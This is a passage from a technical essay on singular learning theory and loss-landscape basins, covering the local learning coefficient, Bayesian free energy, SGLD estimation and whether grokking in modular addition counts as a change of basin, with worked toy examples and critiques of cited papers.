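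Smaller batches or larger learning rates strengthen the entropic force, but they do not necessarily confine a network more firmly. In the perfectly flat valley, doubling T doubles the force but also strengthens the random kicks that can carry a network across. Both the return and the crossing happen twice as fast, and the long-run odds stay the same. If there is also a rise in loss, more noise makes it much easier to cross. The waiting time grows roughly as exp(ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height of the rise, so if ΔL = 10T, doubling T reduces this factor from about 22,000 to about 150.

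An experiment on MNIST suggests that small-batch noise moves networks between valleys, at least early in training. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a network trained with batches of 50 images. From various checkpoints, the researchers continued training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise, and took the endpoint to mark the valley the network had occupied at the checkpoint. They report that early hops favoured flatter valleys whose networks did better on new data. But different endpoints do not by themselves prove a hop, because a network sliding along a single trough of the landscape (ab − 1)² would also reach a different minimum from each checkpoint.

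Suppose a late transition takes a network through a stretch where the loss stays flat but the curvature rises. The transition happens inside one basin if networks regularly cross this stretch under the training settings in use, but the same change in the weights would count as an escape under a different optimizer, batch size or learning rate that made such crossings very rare. Forking the run before the transition and repeating it many times under each group of settings would show how often networks cross within a given number of steps.

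## What does singular learning theory use in place of a basin?

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, divides parameter space into regions instead of testing whether a path joins two networks. It compares the regions by how well they fit the data and how much low-loss volume they contain. This volume is the theory's central quantity, and it also makes noise favour the wide parts of a valley. It depends mainly on how degenerate the best parameter vectors in a region are. The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, measures this degeneracy.

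### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Take a minimum θ* and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than ε above its value at θ*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ and a second number, the multiplicity m, by how this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

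Here c is a positive constant, λ is a rational number and m is a positive whole number. When m = 1, the logarithmic factor equals 1, and halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate.

At a regular minimum in d dimensions, where every curvature is positive, the half-widths of the low-loss ellipsoid are all proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvatures affect only the constant c, so a sharp bowl and a broad one have the same λ.

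Flat directions lower λ. In his AXRP interview, Murfet gives the example of ten weights and a loss that is a sum of eight squares. The two unused weights can vary freely, and λ is 8/2 = 4. A direction in which the loss grows like w⁴ also adds less to λ than a quadratic one. The loss stays below ε for |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. In general, w^(2k) gives λ = 1/(2k). A comment on the forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* points out that the second derivative at the minimum is zero for every k > 1, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

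In the landscape (ab − 1)², every minimum has one curved direction and one flat one, so λ = ½ at all of them. The curvature differs between (2, ½) and (1, 1), but this affects only c. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can alter λ, so rescaling a ReLU unit leaves λ unchanged.

### Two crossing lines of minima

Consider a network that computes ab²x and should return 0 for the input 1. With squared error, its loss is

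L(a, b) = a²b⁴

The loss is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0, so the minima form two lines that cross at the origin. The network computes the same function at all of them, but some are more degenerate than others.

| | Near (0, 1) | Near (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss across the line | about a² | about b⁴ |
| Half-width at tolerance ε | ε^(1/2) | ε^(1/4) |
| Half-width at ε = 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |

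At this tolerance, the low-loss strip is 100 times wider near (1, 0) than near (0, 1), and the ratio grows as ε falls. The Hessian has one positive eigenvalue at (0, 1), so half its rank is ½, which is the correct λ. At (1, 0), the Hessian is zero, so half its rank is 0, although λ is ¼. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use half the rank only as a lower bound on λ.

The loss is exactly zero along the path from (0, 1) down to the origin and then along the other line to (1, 0), so the two minima share a connected piece of the low-loss region at every threshold. Even on the straight line between them, the loss peaks at only 0.022. Yet their degeneracy differs. Larsson's landscape is the same except for the variable names, and in it noise moves a network from the line with λ = ½ to the line with λ = ¼ but not back.

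λ depends on the ball used to define it. The LLC at (0, 1) is ½ in any ball of radius less than 1. A larger ball contains the origin and part of the other line, so the volume of its low-loss region shrinks like ε^(1/4). *Almost Bayesian* (2025) states the general rule that the coefficient of a region is the smallest coefficient at any minimum inside it. Enlarging the ball can therefore lower λ but never raise it.

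### Free energy combines fit and volume

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter vector. It starts with a prior weight φ(θ) for each one and, after n training examples, multiplies it by e^(−nLₙ(θ)), where Lₙ is the average training loss, measured as minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the data. The result, scaled to sum to 1, is the posterior. The free energy of a region R is minus the log of its unscaled weight:

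Fₙ(R) = −log ∫_R e^(−nLₙ(θ)) φ(θ) dθ ≈ nLₙ(θ*) + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. The first term, nLₙ(θ*), is the total loss over the n examples at θ*, the best point in the region, so it measures fit. The second term, λ log n, comes from volume. Points whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum get almost no weight, so the integral is roughly e^(−nLₙ(θ*)) times V(1/n). When m = 1, V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ), so −log V(1/n) is λ log n plus a constant. If m is larger, the formula also contains −(m − 1) log log n.

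The loss a²b⁴ is the same everywhere on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, so only volume matters there. With n = 10⁸, the free energies near (0, 1) and (1, 0) differ by ¼ log n, or about 4.6, so a stretch of line near (1, 0) is about 100 times as probable as one of equal length near (0, 1). When the losses differ, the loss term of the free energy grows in proportion to n, but the volume term grows only in proportion to log n. A degenerate region with a higher loss can therefore be more probable while data are scarce, but a region that fits better must eventually become more probable as n grows.

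The theorem assumes that the loss is analytic, which ReLU networks can violate, and that a technical condition called relatively finite variance holds. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data.

### Is the algebraic geometry necessary?

Critics of singular learning theory have argued in online discussions that it adds little to an idea that goes back to the 1990s. If many parameter vectors give almost the same function, a learner that samples by volume will tend to find that function. Counting the flat directions at a minimum doesn't require algebraic geometry.

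The reply is that counting flat directions works only where the minima form a smooth surface. Take L = a²b², whose minima are again two crossing lines. Away from the origin, λ = ½ on both. At the origin λ is still ½, but m = 2. In the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the low-loss area is

V(ε) = √ε (4 + 2 log(1/ε))

At ε = 10⁻⁸, this area is about 0.0041, five times the combined area of two separate strips with the half-width found at the ends of the lines. About 55% of it lies in a central square that covers one hundredth of the full square's area. As ε goes to zero, that share approaches 100% for a central square of any fixed size. Counting the flat directions along either line would not predict this concentration at the intersection.

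This example needs only ordinary calculus, but algebraic geometry shows that a law of the same form holds for every analytic loss. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that, after a suitable change of coordinates, the excess loss near a minimum becomes a product of powers u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), up to a positive factor. The change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor proportional to |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. If the new coordinates come in several overlapping patches, λ is the smallest value over all of them. For the regular minimum a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv gives u²(1 + v²) and a volume factor |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2, the expected value for a regular minimum.

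The critics have a better point about generalisation. Every minimum of a²b² computes the same function, so we can't infer how the network handles new data from the fact that the intersection is favoured. A function with a low λ also need not be simple in any everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. λ is ½ for learning f₁ but 1/16 for learning f₂, so the model is biased towards the lookup table. They consider the example contrived, and suspect that λ tracks a more general kind of simplicity in real networks. The location of the weights still matters for what counts as a basin, even when the function is the same.

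### Three meanings of a shared singularity

A claim that two networks "share a singularity" could mean three things:

- They lie in the same small neighbourhood of one degenerate point.
- The landscape has the same local geometric type at both, meaning that a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss around one into the loss around the other, apart from a constant.
- They have the same λ.

Having the same local type implies having the same λ, but none of the other implications hold. In the table, a neighbourhood is a ball of radius 0.01.

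| Pair of minima | Same neighbourhood | Same type | Same λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) on a²b⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| (1, 0) and (0, 0) on a²b⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on (ab − 1)² | No | Yes | Yes |

The points in the second pair also have the same multiplicity, although one is on a smooth line and the other is where two lines cross. Every path between the points in the third pair crosses a barrier of 1. So λ describes the kind of place a network is in, and many separate places can be of the same kind.

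### The toy model of superposition

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to calculate some of these quantities exactly. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the toy model in 2022 to study how a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The version here compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

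f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. Each example has a single non-zero input, whose value is random between 0 and 1. Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues prove that some critical points of the loss are arrangements in which the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

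| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with a negative sixth bias | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Each of these values of λ is half the number of curved directions. The hexagon can rotate without changing the loss, which leaves 17 curved directions, so λ is 17/2 = 8.5. In the first pentagon, the network ignores the sixth input and always outputs 0 for it. The sixth arrow and its bias can then vary freely, provided the arrow is short enough, which adds three flat directions and lowers λ to 14/2 = 7. In the second pentagon, the sixth output is always 1/12, the average value of that input. This reduces the loss a little but fixes the bias at 1/12 and the arrow at zero length, so the three flat directions disappear.

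The second pentagon and the hexagon have the same λ but different losses, and they represent different numbers of inputs. They probably also have the same local geometric type. Near each one, the loss is flat only under rotation and quadratic in the other 17 directions, so a change of coordinates relates the two neighbourhoods if both points are minima. We therefore can't determine which of these solutions a network has found from λ, or even from the full local type. We can distinguish them by free energy. The λ log n terms cancel when we compare their free energies, so the hexagon has the lower free energy at leading order because its loss is lower.

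### When does the posterior switch to the hexagon?

The first pentagon has a higher loss than the hexagon but a lower λ, so the formula predicts a trade-off. Their free energies are equal at leading order when

0.06874n + 7 log n = 0.04819n + 8.5 log n

This simplifies to n/log n = 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73, which gives n ≈ 445. The posterior should put more probability on the pentagon with less data than this, and more on the hexagon with more data.

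Chen and colleagues calculate that the switch happens at n = 601 because they include a constant for the prior. The prior favours small weights, and the hexagon's weights are larger, so the constant raises the hexagon's free energy by 2.75 relative to the pentagon's. Their formula gives a quick but not instantaneous change, with the pentagon about six times as probable as the hexagon at n = 500 and the hexagon about six times as probable as the pentagon at n = 700. When they sampled the posterior numerically, the switch appeared between 600 and 700.

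The agreement is less secure than it looks, because the losses in the table are missing a factor of ½. The paper defines the model's probability as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the loss in the free energy should be half the squared error, but the table uses the full squared error. Restoring the ½ raises the leading-order estimate from 445 to about 1,010 and the estimate with the prior constant from 601 to about 1,317.

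| Loss used | λ log n only | With the prior constant |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, as in the paper | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error, as the probability model requires | 1,010 | 1,317 |

Perhaps the sampling also left out the ½, in which case the prediction matches the experiment. If the sampling included the ½, the constants that the formula neglects must be large, because the total constant would have to be about −3 instead of 2.75 to put the switch at about 650. That is possible, since the constant depends on the curvatures as well as the prior. Chen and colleagues warn that the constant terms are poorly understood and can matter a lot at small n. The experiment is good evidence that the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon, but weaker evidence that the formula can predict when the switch happens.

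### A posterior can jump where training cannot

The switch from pentagon to hexagon is a Bayesian phase transition, in which posterior weight shifts from one region to another as n grows. Nothing has to travel between the regions. Chen and colleagues call these regions phases and define each one by the number of corners in the arrangement of arrows and the number of positive biases. They checked that most posterior samples in a phase were close to its polygon. A phase serves as the basin here, but researchers choose its boundaries, and a barrier need not surround it.

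In a dynamical transition, the loss during a single training run stays on a plateau near one critical point, then drops to a plateau near another. Chen and colleagues trained the toy model by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting from four-cornered arrangements or from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus were at the losses of the known critical points, and the estimated λ rose with each drop in loss. One sequence went from a four-cornered arrangement to the first pentagon and then to the second.

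They never saw SGD move from a pentagon to the hexagon, which is the clearest transition in the posterior. They suggest that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier. The barriers that path-based definitions measure therefore matter for training even where they don't affect the posterior.

SGD can also move to a region that is less probable under the posterior. By the paper's formula, the second pentagon becomes more probable than the first only at about n = 1,600. At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, the first is still about 30 times as probable, yet some runs went from the first to the second.

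Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two phases at some sample size n. They found such a counterpart for most of the transitions they observed, and their analysis was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis is consistent with the point above because it does not imply that a run makes the transition at the corresponding sample size, or that training steps play the role of data.

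Singular learning theory concerns Bayesian posteriors, so applying it to gradient descent requires a further assumption. Lau and colleagues say that λ's role in what a model tends to learn is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link to stages of SGD training conjectural. Murfet says that no rigorous argument yet justifies extending results about more data to longer training.

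Larsson's result about noise gives a reason for noisy descent to drift towards more degenerate minima. But it concerns motion within a set of exact minima, so it does not explain a jump from one loss plateau to another. Researchers who apply the theory to training usually make the assumption in a local form. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model, with a prior centred on the checkpoint. This makes λ measurable along a run, but it does not show that the free energy determines where the run goes next.

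### Estimating λ by sampling

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of network. For others, Lau and colleagues estimate it from how much the loss rises when random noise disturbs the weights:

λ̂ = (n / log n) × [average of Lₙ(θ) over the samples − Lₙ(θ*)]

The samples come from a flattened and localised posterior, with density proportional to

exp(−(n / log n) Lₙ(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²)

The last term keeps them near θ*, and γ sets how strongly. A single weight with loss w⁴ shows why the estimate works. If k = n/log n and we ignore the localising term, the density is proportional to exp(−kw⁴), so the average of w⁴ is 1/(4k). Multiplying by k gives ¼, the correct λ. The same calculation gives ½ for a quadratic direction, whatever its curvature.

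In a large network, the procedure is:

1. Start at the trained parameter vector θ*.
2. Take a small step down the loss on a random batch of examples, with a pull back towards θ* and some added random noise. This method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).
3. Repeat until the loss stops rising, and discard everything up to that point.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at θ*, and multiply by n/log n.

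Lau and colleagues tested their estimates of the learning coefficient, λ, on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived the true value. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They then trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Training loss could not be used to distinguish most of these runs because it reached zero in them. The true λ is unknown for these networks, so only the comparison between runs is informative.

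Murfet likewise thinks the absolute values for language models are most likely wrong, but he has more confidence that changes in the estimate reflect real changes in the network. He also notes that deep linear networks are less degenerate than ordinary ones in important ways, so success with them may not carry over.

The estimate is sensitive to the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the samples don't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. A large γ hides the shape of the landscape, while a small one lets the sampler drift away from θ*. If the sampler reaches a point with lower loss than θ*, the estimate can be negative, although λ itself cannot be. Lau and colleagues had to tune the settings separately for networks of different sizes, and they only conjecture that the localised version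 has the same λ as the ball in the definition.

Better tuning may not fix every problem. *From Global to Local* (2025) finds that existing proofs of SGLD's convergence rest on assumptions that probably don't hold for neural networks, and that degeneracy can make samplers diverge. For a small network that had grokked, *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 157 ± 57 for the whole network but 147 ± 2 for one block, and no setting gave a valid, positive value for a single inactive unit.

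Two methods partly avoid the need for the sampler. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables, and these exact values can be used to test samplers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume. Its method needs only a few samples and works far from a minimum, but it measures volume at a chosen tolerance instead of the exponent λ.

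### What λ leaves out at a real checkpoint

Bushnaq and colleagues describe two problems that even a perfect sampler would leave. First, unless a network is at the lowest possible loss, nearby networks may have the same loss but compute different functions, and λ counts the freedom to move between them as degeneracy. Second, λ is defined only at a local minimum, but researchers often study networks that have not finished training. To deal with both, Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the original network. The original network always has a behavioural loss of zero, so it is always at a minimum.

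The third problem is that λ describes the limit of zero tolerance, in which even a tiny curvature counts fully. They therefore also measure the exponent at a finite tolerance:

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε

Suppose the loss is c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.01. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴ = 10⁻⁸. (The paper puts the crossover at c^(1/4), which appears to be an error.) λ(ε) is about ¼ at tolerances well above 10⁻⁸, where the quartic term dominates, and about ½ at tolerances well below it, where the quadratic term dominates. Since a posterior with n examples responds to loss differences of about 1/n, it would take far more than 100 million examples to reveal the true λ of ½.

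A checkpoint midway through a late transition has all three problems. Researchers have nonetheless tracked estimates of λ during grokking and transformer training. If the estimate changes between two checkpoints under fixed sampler settings, the landscape around the network has probably changed qualitatively. But the estimate would also change along the zero-loss path from (0, 1) to (1, 0) on a²b⁴. It would be the same at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on (ab − 1)², even though no low-loss path connects them.

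## Is grokking a change of basin?

Grokking is a good test of the definitions because the network's behaviour changes almost completely while its training loss stays low. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 53, the answer for 40 and 20 is 7.

There are p² possible pairs, or 2,809 when p = 53. The network trains on some of them, and the rest form the validation set. It soon answers every training pair correctly but still gets most validation pairs wrong. Validation accuracy rises only after much more training, often abruptly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes this as a switch from a memorising solution, which has low training loss and high test loss, to a generalising solution, which has low training and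 test loss.

Two papers describe this switch differently. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes it as a transition from a memorising basin with a high LLC to a generalising basin with a low one. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars et al., 2026) describes a network that enters the low-loss region of the training data and keeps moving through it until it reaches the part that overlaps with the low-loss region of the validation data.

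Both descriptions could be right, because Cullen and colleagues distinguish basins by their LLC, which doesn't require a barrier between them. They did not measure a barrier, and they describe the optimiser as moving "within the low-loss landscape". Their account depends on the LLC falling, while Tian and colleagues' account depends on the region being connected.

### The LLC during grokking

Cullen and colleagues trained a network with one layer of K = 1,024 hidden units that square their input. A unit responds to the pair (a, b) with (s_a + t_b)², where s_a and t_b are its incoming weights for the two numbers. The network has 53 outputs, one for each answer, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' responses. The researchers used squared error and a weight decay of 0.00001, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. In their baseline set-up, the network trains on 40%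 of the pairs for 100,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The training loss collapsed almost immediately. The estimated LLC rose to a peak while validation accuracy was still poor, then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed during this time, and the LLC estimate used only the training data. The researchers found similar patterns with other values of p, widths, learning rates and weight decays.

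They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature. The trace followed the LLC closely through the transition, but once both accuracies had levelled off, the trace began to rise while the LLC kept falling until it reached a plateau. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while sharpening the directions that remained important.

The rise before the peak doesn't fit a simple picture of two basins, in which the LLC would stay level until the network switched. The gradual decline is harder to interpret, because the average over 100 seeds would fall smoothly even if each run's LLC dropped suddenly but at a different time.

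### Do the formulas put the two solutions in the claimed order?

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the LLC of each solution. For the generalising solution, they count the directions in parameter space that change the function. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c² changes nothing, so 3p − 1 directions matter. Each adds ½ to the LLC, which gives

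λ = ½K(3p − 1)

This is the value for a generic solution, in which all K units are active and no special relations hold between them.

For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues build on Yuandong Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), which divides grokking into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training labels using nearly random hidden features. Each hidden unit then independently learns a useful feature, which for modular addition is a wave of a single frequency. Finally, the units begin to interact and learn the missing features. Cullen and colleagues model the first stage by freezing the incoming weights at random values. Only the outgoing weights can then vary, so the LLC is half the number of outputs times the number of independent features. They bound this value rather than calculate it exactly.

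| Solution | Weights free to vary | Formula | LLC for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | Outgoing only | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper bound | Outgoing only | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic | All | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

The order of these values is the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues claim. The generic generalising LLC is about three times the upper bound for the memorising LLC.

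They do allow for non-generic solutions. If the trained network effectively uses only K_eff distinct units, its LLC is ½K_eff(3p − 1), or 79 per unit. This is below the memorising upper bound if K_eff is at most 343, and below the lower bound if K_eff is at most 35. Cullen and colleagues do not report how many effective units their trained networks had.

The upper bound is the relevant one. Sums of responses of the form (s_a + t_b)² can reproduce any function of the pair (a, b), so 1,024 units with random weights give 1,024 independent features on a training set of this size. With frozen features, the memorising solution therefore has an LLC of exactly 27,136, and the generalising solution has a lower LLC if it effectively uses no more than about a third of the units.

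An experiment by Cullen and colleagues makes a very small number of effective units unlikely. For a fixed p, the final LLC estimate grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalised. They conclude that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant units added. The number of effective units could still grow with width while remaining below a third of the total.

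The two formulas also can't be compared directly, because one freezes the incoming weights and the other lets them vary. Cullen and colleagues do not derive the memorising LLC with all the weights free, but we can estimate it by counting the directions in which the loss curves. If the minima around the solution form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, the LLC is half the number of curved directions. At zero training loss, the number of curved directions cannot exceed the number of independent errors the network can make on the training data.

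There are about 1,123 training pairs and 53 outputs. The loss doesn't depend on the average error on each output, so there are 1,122 × 53 = 59,466 independent errors, and the LLC can be at most half that, 29,733. Freeing the incoming weights can only add curved directions, so the LLC of the memorising solution should be between 27,136 and 29,733 if the features are still as varied as random ones.

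The same maximum applies to a generalising network on the training loss, so its LLC cannot be 80,896. That value is too high even for the loss on all 2,809 pairs, where the maximum is 74,412. The generic formula assumes that any two different quadratic functions the network might compute differ on at least one pair in the data, but two such functions can agree on every pair of numbers.

The generalising solution may therefore have the lower LLC, but neither the formulas nor the measured values settle whether it does. Cullen and colleagues found that changing the sampler's settings changed the estimate for a single network by orders of magnitude, so they compare only estimates made with the same settings. Their estimator multiplies the rise in loss by 30, so an estimate of 27,136 would require a rise of about 900, even though a network that always gives the average answer has a loss of only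 about 0.5.

### Grokking along a single valley floor

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe a kind of grokking in which the LLC would not change at all. They study gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps and weight decay of strength μ:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − μθ

They prove that training has two phases as μ goes to zero. The weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay and settle on a connected set of minima. Weight decay then moves them slowly along this set towards smaller weights, over a time of about 1/μ. The theorem doesn't imply that the test loss improves, but smaller weights often go with better generalisation, so the slow second phase could explain the delay in grokking.

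*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, has to learn to add three numbers from one example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The training loss is zero everywhere on the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. Training quickly brings the weights to this plane, then moves them along it to the point where they are smallest, (1, 1, 1). This is the only point on the plane where the model adds any three numbers correctly.

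Suppose the model first reaches (3, 0, 0), where it triples the first number and ignores the other two. On the straight line from there to (1, 1, 1), the training loss stays at zero, the curvature doesn't change and the LLC stays at ½. The model therefore groks without changing basin in the training loss under any of the four definitions.

Other linear models grok. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) solves the training dynamics of one trained with squared error. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, find grokking in logistic regression, where training lingers in nearly flat directions before it reaches the global minimum. The loss is convex in both cases, so along a straight path between two parameter settings it never rises above the line joining the losses at the endpoints. Grokking therefore does not require a barrier, although a deeper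 network might still have one.

Boursier and colleagues assume that the Hessian has the same rank at every minimum in the connected set. The LLC is half this rank, so it must stay constant during the slow phase. They note that real networks can also have exceptional, more degenerate minima. Cullen and colleagues' network may have moved towards one of these, perhaps as weight decay shrank the weights of redundant units to zero.

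Another possibility is that the LLC estimate fell because the curvature changed. The sampler pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, which reduces the contribution of directions with low curvature. With Cullen and colleagues' settings, a direction with curvature h should add

½ × 30h/(30h + 5)

to the estimate, although its contribution to the true LLC is ½ for any positive h. The estimated contribution is 0.49 for h = 10 but only 0.03 for h = 0.01.

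Suppose three directions start with curvature 1, then one sharpens to 10 while the other two flatten to 0.01. The true LLC stays at 1.5, but the estimate falls from 1.29 to 0.55 and the trace rises from 3 to about 10. Changes in curvature could therefore explain why the LLC estimate and the trace moved together at first and diverged later. Repeating the measurements with a larger multiplier and a weaker pull would bring each direction's contribution closer to ½. A drop in the estimate under those settings would be much better evidence that the network had become more degenerate.

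### Is the low-loss region of the training data connected?

Tian and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, which has 9,409 input pairs. To test whether low-loss paths connect independently trained models, they took ten pairs of models and moved one model in each pair towards the other a layer at a time, retraining it along the way. On the full dataset, the loss along the paths stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. They conjecture that all parameter vectors with a loss of at most 0.0015 on the full dataset form a single connected region.

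The low-loss region of the training data matters more for grokking than that of the full dataset. A memorising network has a high loss on the validation data, so it lies outside the full dataset's low-loss region. The training data's low-loss region is larger and could have separate pieces that contain only memorising networks. Tian and colleagues also found a path between two models on a training set alone, but for a different task, x^y modulo 97. That path is little evidence that the whole training region for addition is connected.

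A training run gives more direct evidence because it traces its own path through the loss landscape. Tian and colleagues' grokking run trained on half of the pairs and reached 100% training accuracy at around epoch 1,000. Cross-entropy loss can keep falling after every answer is correct, and the training loss then fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time validation accuracy approached 99%. When the network first memorised the data, it was therefore still outside the training region at a loss threshold of 0.0015, and roughly on the boundary at 0.002.

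The full loss is the average of the losses on two nearly equal halves, so a full loss of at most 0.0015 means a training loss of at most about 0.003. If the conjecture is true, all networks with a full loss this low lie in one piece of the training region at a threshold of 0.003. A memorising network would belong to the same piece if further training took it to one of these solutions without its training loss exceeding 0.003. This argument wouldn't apply to memorising networks that never grok.

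Tian and colleagues set weight decay to zero in the same run, so movement towards smaller weights under weight decay cannot fully explain grokking. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) equates grokking with norm minimisation on the zero-loss set, a definition too narrow to include this case. Boursier and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case either, because it requires the weights to stay bounded without weight decay. That condition fails when a classifier can separate its training data perfectly.

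### A data split that prevents grokking

Because a + b = b + a, a training pair (a, b) also gives the answer for (b, a). Tian and colleagues constructed a split on which the network does not grok by always putting (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side. They kept the model, the optimiser and the number of training pairs the same. Training accuracy still rose, but validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs.

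This split provides less information than a random one. If we ignore order, a random half of the pairs includes about 75% of the possible additions, but the symmetric half includes only 50%. The network grokked again when the researchers put 60% of the mirrored pairs on the same side of the split, but not at 70%. With smaller random training sets, it grokked on 45% of the pairs, but not fully on 40%. In both experiments, grokking required the training data to include roughly two-thirds of the additions.

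The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training data can prevent grokking, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that misaligned low-loss regions cause it. Memorisation implies some misalignment, because a memorising network has low loss on the training data but high loss on the validation data. The networks trained on the symmetric split also memorised, so their low-loss regions were misaligned too, but they did not grok. Tian and colleagues accept that misalignment is not enough and that the training data must also contain enough information about the task.

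They can measure the alignment only indirectly. For the task x^y, they trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay on increasingly large datasets. Memorisation became rarer and eventually disappeared, while generalisation without delay became more common. In another test, they tried to lower the training loss while raising the validation loss, and found this harder with more data. But training accuracy also fell in that test, and they acknowledge that the larger tasks may simply have been harder to learn.

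### The missing straight-line measurement

No one appears to have published the loss along the straight line between a memorising checkpoint and a generalising checkpoint from the same run, with or without aligning the hidden units. This leaves the first two definitions untested for the networks where grokking is most puzzling.

The closest measurements are in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, which compares branches of one training run after each has generalised. In modular addition, the test-loss barrier between the branches' generalising checkpoints was low even when the branches had separated well before validation accuracy rose. This suggests that such branches often reach the same linear basin, but does not show whether the memorising network was also in that basin.

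The paper also shows why both losses need to be measured along the line between memorising and generalising checkpoints. In a task with a different penalty on the weights, the test-loss barrier between generalising checkpoints was near zero for most branching times. The training-loss barrier fell towards zero only for late branches, so for earlier branches the two losses would lead to different conclusions about whether the checkpoints share a basin.

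A simple, direct test would be to save checkpoints before, during and after the transition, and measure training and validation loss at about 50 points along the straight line in weight space from each memorising checkpoint to the final network. Researchers could then repeat the measurements after matching the two networks' hidden units. Matching may matter less here than between independent runs, because each unit in the final network developed from the same unit in the checkpoint, but units could still exchange roles as they learn new features.

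### The verdict under each definition

The training and validation losses define different landscapes, so the table gives a separate answer for each. Here, a low-loss region is one whose loss threshold is well below the memorising network's validation loss.

| Definition | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss on the straight line | Unknown for transformers and the quadratic network; same basin in the linear examples | Not the same basin, because the memorising endpoint is already too high |
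| Low loss on the line after alignment | Unknown for the same networks | Not the same basin, for the same reason |
| Any low-loss path | Same basin at thresholds above the highest loss the run reaches between the checkpoints | Not the same basin; the network enters a low-loss region when it groks |
| Shared degenerate structure | Possibly different, because the LLC estimate falls | Undefined for the memorising network unless it is at a minimum of the validation loss |

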